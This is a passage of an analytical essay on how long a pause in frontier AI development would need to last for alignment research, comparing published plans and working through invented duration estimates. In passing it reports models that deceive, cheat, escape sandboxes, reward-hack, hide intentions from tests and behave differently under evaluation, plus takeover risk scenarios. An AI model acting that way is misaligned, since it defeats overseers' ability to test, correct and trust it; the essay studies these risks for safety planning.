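
### Learning only from existing models

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known scientific objection to an early hold. She argued that alignment depends on tight feedback loops, in which researchers find a fault in a system, correct it and check the result. A pause then would have restricted researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align quite well.

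She pointed to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as a natural experiment. Alignment researchers had no general system to study, so they worked on theory and toy problems. She judged that most of this work did little good and that some of it spread misleading ideas, and she expected a pause to bring back this "winter". She also saw alignment and capability research as almost inseparable, so stopping one would hold back the other.

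A hold now would differ from those years because researchers have models that deceive, cheat and break out of sandboxes, and AI labour to study them with. Belrose's own emphasis on observing real systems is therefore a good argument for a hold that keeps existing models running. Carlsmith separately calls alignment research on actual AI systems the key goal of restraining capability.

But her objection does imply a limit on what researchers can learn from one long hold. Suppose each month of study finds a third of the faults still undiscovered in a model. Researchers would find 91% of them in six months and 99% in a year, so the second six months would add very little. However long the hold lasted, they would not find faults that only the next model has.

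Belrose also worried that a developer resuming after a hold could jump several steps at once, because computer chips would have kept improving. She calculated that chips doubling in price-performance every 2.5 years would be 16 times better after ten years. After one year they would be only about 1.3 times better. Better training methods would add to the jump if research on them continued. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which would reduce it by a factor of 2.8 in a year. With both gains, the same money would buy about 3.7 times as much effective training after a one-year hold as before it. The hold's rules could prevent most of that jump by limiting how fast developers may scale up afterwards.

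David Manheim replied in the same debate that Belrose was attacking a proposal nobody had made. He wanted a lasting regime under which developers could build a more powerful system once they had shown it to be safe, not a temporary stop that expired. Belrose doubted that governments would ever agree to such a regime, and thought that a global one strong enough to work would risk permanent tyranny.

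Carlsmith's version of the same idea answers more of her scientific objection. He would apply the restraint again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to meet the safety standard and move on, so researchers would get a new system to learn from after every step. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one pause during which researchers solve alignment for good.

### Whether findings carry over to stronger models

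How many steps this takes depends on how well findings from one model hold for the next. Alexander says they might not hold, because he expects models to act more independently, scheme more coherently, have more options that their training never covered, and generalise in stranger ways as they approach superintelligence. He thinks today's alignment methods might still roughly work on models as able as the best people, but that superintelligence will need much stronger assurance.

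A hold at Min-H is attractive partly because it avoids this problem for human researchers. They would only have to align the model they have, which would then align its successors. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems that start out well enough aligned, wise and competent make each later generation better in all three respects. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this basin exists but don't know how hard it is to enter. In a hold at a lower level, findings would have to carry over before any handoff.

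Experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence. The training methods from Chen and colleagues' agents kept working on somewhat larger models, but a top method from Wen and colleagues' agents gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early Claude Opus 4.8 shows that a weaker model can help align a slightly stronger one when the stronger one is already available to test.

None of these experiments involved a model that was hiding its intentions. Because models can often tell tests apart from real use, a test that worked on one model may not measure the same thing in the next. Redwood Research warns that improvements made on a scheming model may not transfer to one that isn't scheming, though it expects results on how to draw out a model's abilities to transfer more often. Entirely new behaviour, such as Mythos Preview's notes to an imaginary reviewer, is also a problem.

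Some findings should hold up better than others as models become more capable. A measured failure rate applies to one model in one setting. If a sandbox contained one model, that is little evidence that it would contain one better at hacking. A finding about causes, such as Anthropic's on reward hacking, seems more likely to hold up, although a stronger model may express the same fault differently.

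The search method may carry over to new models best. Chen and colleagues' agents cost less than $1,000 for each failure they worked on. Training a frontier model costs far more than training their small one, but a team with its tests ready could still repeat the search on each new model instead of relying on old results.

Small steps make this easier. If a safety result has a 90% chance of surviving each step up in capability, a team that took five steps without retesting would be relying on a result with only a 59% chance of still holding. But retesting at every step takes time, and a fault that appears only after 42 days of continuous use adds at least 42 days to each step. Five steps would need at least 210 days of testing, or about seven months, and running agents in parallel could not shorten it.

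## Estimates of how long a hold must last

Proposed holds range from two months to several decades, and some published plans allow less time for the whole hold than seven months of testing would take. Most of the figures are based on how long governments or companies might tolerate a hold, and few on how long the research would take.

### How much time political will would buy

Greenblatt (2025) orders plans by how much political will each needs in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and gives safety work about ten years, while AI capability rises slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then makes a quick and possibly "janky" handoff. Plan D has only a small team with limited computing power inside a company,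 and in Plan E hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort.

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Extra time can't explain the whole gap, because the plans also differ in how much work goes into safety. The two to nine months in Plan C are one company's lead over its rivals, which doesn't depend on how long alignment takes.

A company could escape that limit by letting its rivals pass it. It would stop scaling, put everything into safety and give its results to whoever builds the next model. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen call this "self-immolation". They think company heads would probably refuse, and that rivals might not use the results properly. In Redwood Research's plan for an imaginary company, a coordinated pause of more than four months already counts as long.

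### The ten years in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, which published it, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

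Only part of the ten years is a hold. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes two complete pauses. The first lasts about six months in 2029, while governments install equipment for checking each other's data centres. The second is open-ended and holds AI at the level of the top human experts. It lasts two to five years in the scenario, depending on whether it starts in the mid or late 2030s.

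Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains on Astral Codex Ten why the plan should not take much longer than a decade or two:

- Treaties collapse. The START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Some chips will stay hidden. The project estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. A secret programme using the other 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach rapid self-improvement.
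- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a university's computers may one day be enough to train a dangerous model.
- Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue while people wait for AI that might help prevent them.

These are reasons to finish within a certain time, but they don't show that the research needs ten years or that ten years would be enough.

The agreement between this plan and Greenblatt's Plan A is weak evidence for the ten-year figure, because the two aren't independent. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Greenblatt among the six authors of AI 2040.

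### Judgements about the research itself

Kokotajlo, who argues more directly from the work involved, told 80,000 Hours that three months is far too short and that alignment will probably take more than a year. A capable model may hide its misalignment, so researchers can't count on quick feedback from tests. Developers may also need several new kinds of model to reach superintelligence, each with several training runs, and may have to stop and restart some of those runs.

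He adds that safe designs may be slower to build. Today's models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. If a model that reasoned in internal numbers were five times as efficient, a developer that kept to readable text would need five times the computation for the same result. With a fixed number of chips, much of the extra computation would have to come from running them for longer.

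Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could finish the alignment research even in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, as able as people and thinking 100 times faster, could finish it in a few years. His more optimistic guess is that it would first take a couple of years to develop AI systems that trustworthy. These are judgements from experience, and he doesn't give a duration for each step.

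The Machine Intelligence Research Institute prepares for a much longer stop. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) prioritises building the ability to restrict dangerous AI development, including by a complete halt, for when the political will exists. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think five years, for example, might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They also expect governments to want years to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentrated power.

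This is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, since leaders can more easily end a long halt early than negotiate an extension to a short one. But one reader objected that the draft blurs the difference between needing decades and possibly needing them. The same reader pointed out that, besides time, stronger models to study and more chips for experiments also help, and a strict halt gives them up.

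Some people want even more time for reasons other than alignment research. In the comments on the announcement of AI 2040, one person preferred either a full stop of more than 25 years or tight limits on chips, which he thought might give 15–30 years. Another wanted to use the extra time to raise human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence. Someone replied that this would be almost impossible to do for most of the world within 30 years. AI labour could do little to speed this up, because children still have to grow up.

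| Proposal | Length | Where the length comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plan C, one company alone | 2–9 months | The company's lead over its rivals |
| Plan B, with the US government | 1–3 years | The lead the government can secure |
| Plan A, with international cooperation | About 10 years | A high level of political will |
| First pause in AI 2040 | About 6 months | Time to install verification equipment |
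| Whole delay in AI 2040 | 10 years | The likely life of a treaty and the speed of hidden projects |
| Kokotajlo, with a billion fast AI researchers | A few years | Judgement about the research |
| Kokotajlo, with human researchers only | Probably more than 10 years | Judgement about the research |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Possibly decades | Uncertainty about how hard alignment is |

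### Adding up the steps

None of these lengths comes from adding up research steps that can't overlap. A rough sum is possible for a project made of repeated rounds:

shortest time = rounds × (experiment + tests + review) + final trial use

Anthropic describes this kind of loop on its Alignment Science Blog. Researchers audit a model at several points in its training, look for the cause of any warning sign, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change their plan.

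Here are three invented projects. Every duration in them is an assumption.

In the repair project, researchers fix a fault in an existing model by redoing only the last stage of its training. They need four rounds, each with two weeks of experiments and a week of review. Staff then use the repaired model under close watch for six weeks, which brings the total to 18 weeks.

The retraining project deals with a fault that comes from pretraining, so every attempt needs a new model of the same capability. The project has three rounds, each with a three-month training run, a month of tests and a month of review. Three months of trial use follow, for a total of 18 months.

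The theory project starts with five new ideas, each of which depends on the one before and takes two years at human pace. Researchers don't know what to train until they have all five, so the same 18 months of retraining comes afterward, for a total of 11.5 years. If AI systems think ten times faster than people, and people don't need to follow each step, the ideas take one year and the whole project takes 2.5 years.

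| How the five ideas get done | Total length |
|---|---|
| At human pace | 11.5 years |
| Ten times faster, and people spend three months absorbing each idea | 3.75 years |
| Ten times faster, and people don't follow each step | 2.5 years |
| 100 times faster, and people spend three months absorbing each idea | 2.85 years |
| 100 times faster, and people don't follow each step | 1.6 years |

At 100 times human speed, the five ideas take just over five weeks of thinking, but people need 15 months to absorb them. At that speed, the time needed therefore depends much more on whether people have to understand each idea than on making the models even faster.

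### What more workers would change

The 18-month estimate for retraining is based on the project having all the workers it can use. Suppose the project also contains 2,000 researcher-years of divisible work, such as writing tests and reading records of the model's behaviour. In the worst case, the team does none of this work during the training runs, and the time it takes is added to the critical path, much as in Brent's bound. In the best case, the team does as much of it as possible during the runs.

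| Effective researchers | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.5 years | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 100,000 | 1.52 years | 1.5 years |

Increasing the number of effective researchers from 100 to 1,000 saves 18 years, while increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 saves at most about two months. With a good schedule, about 1,300 effective researchers are enough to reach the 18-month minimum.

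If copies of a model duplicate one another's work as heavily as in the earlier example, where a thousand copies counted as about 32 researchers, 1,300 effective researchers would take about 1.7 million copies. Chan and colleagues think one developer could run millions of copies, but that would use all its chips. A developer that also needs chips for training runs may therefore be short of labour, at least until it reduces the duplication.

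The amount of labour needed can't explain the length of the second pause in AI 2040. Alexander expects tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work during that pause. A billion researchers would finish the 2,000 researcher-years of work considered here in about a minute, and would then wait 18 months.

### Replacing assumptions with measurements

There is evidence from 2026 for some of the durations. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours searching for better training data for an early Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic took roughly a month to rebuild its system of RL environments. Experts graded the open-ended papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment within days. OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after recognising the Hugging Face attack.

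The estimate for trial use rests on how long failures went unnoticed. OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face attack after about eight days and had recorded the Medicare breach after 54 days. A fault that takes 1,000 hours to appear adds 42 days, which brings the longer figure to 96 days.

| Duration | Shortest | Assumed | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair experiments, per round | 2.5 days | 2 weeks | 1 month |
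| Full training run | 56 days | 3 months | 3 months or more |
| Review, per round | 3 days | 1 week (repair) or 1 month (retraining) | 37 days |
| Trial use | 8 days | 6 weeks (repair) or 3 months (retraining) | 96 days |
| Whole repair project | 30 days | 18 weeks | 1 year |
| Whole retraining project | 9 months | 18 months | 19 months or more |

The 56 days are calculated, not measured, for a run that gets four times the usual chips. The month of tests in each retraining round is not based on a good measurement, and it stays fixed throughout.

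The shortest column is a poor basis for planning because it depends on everything going quickly, and an eight-day trial would have ended more than six weeks before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. The longest column probably overstates review time, because OpenAI's 37 days included an investigation that a planned experiment wouldn't need.

### The inputs that matter most

Doubling one input at a time shows which ones deserve the most attention.

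| Input doubled | Repair project (18 weeks) | Retraining project (18 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 30 weeks | 33 months |
| Length of experiments or training run | 26 weeks | 27 months |
| Trial use | 24 weeks | 21 months |
| Review | 22 weeks | 21 months |

The number of rounds matters most in both projects, and no one has measured it. In the theory project, the number of ideas and the time each one takes matter more than everything else combined. At human pace, ten ideas instead of five would lengthen the project from 11.5 to 21.5 years.

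Researchers can't know in advance how many retraining rounds a project will need, so it is better to plan with probabilities. If each round has a one-in-three chance of producing an acceptable model, the project will need three rounds on average, but it may need many more.

| Length of hold | Retraining rounds that fit | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1 | 33% |
| 13 months | 2 | 56% |
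| 18 months | 3 | 70% |
| 23 months | 4 | 80% |
| 33 months | 6 | 91% |

The 18-month hold fails three times in ten, even though its length matches the average. A 90% chance of success would require a hold almost twice as long. A fault that appears in the last week of trial use adds eight months, because it requires another round and another trial.

With enough chips, teams could save some rounds by running every possible follow-up experiment in advance. If each experiment had three possible results, the repair project would still take 12 weeks, because the four reviews have to happen one after another. The same method would shorten the retraining project from 18 months to ten, but it would require 13 full training runs at once. Few developers, if any, could do that at frontier scale.

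### What fits into the published lengths

The table counts complete rounds, on the assumed durations, and leaves time at the end for trial use.

| Length of hold | Repair rounds | Retraining rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| 9 months | 11 | 1 |
| 1 year | 15 | 1 |
| 3 years | 50 | 6 |
| 10 years | 171 | 23 |

Greenblatt's Plan C leaves time for a repair project only if the company's lead is longer than about four months, and even a nine-month lead allows only one attempt at retraining. Three years, the upper end of Plan B, is enough for six attempts. Ten years allows more retraining than anyone is likely to need, but it is a year and a half too short for the theory project at human pace. Anyone who expects alignment to need several new ideas, and doubts that AI can speed up the search for them, has a good reason to ask for a longer hold than AI 2040 proposes.

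Kokotajlo estimates that a billion fast researchers would need a few years. If he means three, that allows six rounds of retraining, or three rounds and 18 months of thought, which at 100 times human speed is 150 years of thinking. That is far more than the ten years in the theory project, so his estimate has a lot of slack unless training runs take up most of the time.

Longer holds are also more likely to collapse. If the risk of collapse stays the same from year to year, the chance that an agreement lasts for the whole hold is e^(−t/m), where t is the length of the hold and m is the average life of such agreements. Alexander's two examples suggest trying values of two and thirty years for m.

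| Project | Chance of finishing before collapse, 2-year average | Same, 30-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, 18 weeks | 84% | 99% |
| Retraining, 18 months | 47% | 95% |
| Theory with fast AI, 2.5 years | 29% | 92% |
| Theory at human pace, 11.5 years | 0.3% | 68% |

If agreements are as fragile as the Iran deal, planners should prefer research with a short critical path, even when they think deeper research would work better. Two cases are too few to show which average is nearer the truth. Kokotajlo says he would favour a decades-long stop if he became convinced that such deals were stable.

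### Whether a short hold is worthless

A hold shorter than a project's critical path can still be useful, because the research can start before the hold and continue after it. In Soares's model, one extra year was enough to finish a 25-year chain. In general,

hold needed = critical path − time left before dangerous models

Amodei warned in September that a swarm able to take over the internet might be 6–12 months away. A developer that began the 18-month retraining project then would have needed a hold of 6–12 months, while one that waited for the hold to begin would need the full 18 months.

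Early work shortens the hold only if its results still apply to the model that developers end up holding. The final training round and trial use have to involve that model or one very like it. Building tests and checking AI reviewers are safer to do early, as is conceptual work, which doesn't need the newest model. If fast AI systems finished the five ideas beforehand, the theory project would need a hold of 18 months instead of 2.5 years.

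After six months, the repair project has been complete for eight weeks. The retraining project has one new model that people have tested and reviewed but not used. The theory project, with AI thinking ten times faster, is halfway through its third idea. Researchers can resume the unfinished work later, but working through two and a half of the five ideas may not make any model safer in the meantime.

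A short hold might also help people get a longer one. In Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, AI systems would work on verification technology and on demonstrations of risk that could persuade governments. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a crash programme to build fully monitored data centres would take 6–18 months. If governments had to switch off existing data centres in the meantime, no AI labour would be available for alignment. Kits that let a data centre run models but block large training runs would avoid this. Agents could then continue theoretical work and perhaps small repairs, but not retraining.

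A long hold doesn't guarantee progress either. Kokotajlo's group has run about ten tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, that start from an agreement like Plan A. In one, the governments cut computing power sharply without regard to how people used it. Few people could work with the AI systems, the systems did no automated alignment research, and there was little progress over several years. A new US administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something similar happened about twice. The players chose these outcomes, so the games are not evidence of how likely they are. But governments could plausibly restrict alignment researchers as tightly as everyone else, and a hold that did so would waste the extra time.

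A failed hold can leave things worse than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that AI 2040 pauses software progress from about 2030 while chip production continues. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, developers could race ahead with 10,000 times the computing power they had when the pause began. At the 2030–2033 growth rate, computing power would increase tenfold during even an 18-month hold.

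The AI Futures Project proposes building the new data centres where the rival country could reach them, so that they can be destroyed if the deal collapses. Kokotajlo thinks a collapse would then leave the world no worse off than if there had been no deal, and that the world would understand AI somewhat better. Limiting chip production during the hold would be simpler, but researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

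### Holds without an end date

Several people think a hold should end when developers meet a safety standard rather than on a fixed date, as in Helen Toner's "enough time" and AI 2040's second pause. If each round of retraining has a one-in-three chance of success, a fixed 18-month hold ends with the project unfinished in 30% of cases. In another 33%, the first round succeeds and the hold could have ended after eight months. A hold that ends only on success also lasts 18 months on average, but always ends with the project finished.

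The drawback is that some such holds would be very long. About one in eleven would last longer than 33 months, and about one in 58 longer than four years and five months. Companies and governments may refuse to sign something that could last that long. One compromise is a fixed term that ends unless it is renewed. Anthropic's six-week training delay, which Amodei may extend in January, is a small step of this kind.

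An open-ended hold also depends on someone judging correctly that the standard has been met. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, most probably in the first years, when they have the least experience. If reviewers wrongly approved one unsafe model in ten, and each round had a one-in-three chance of producing a safe model, one hold in six would end with the approval of an unsafe one. Adding a second team with independent blind spots would reduce that to about one in 50, without lengthening the hold if both teams worked at the same time.
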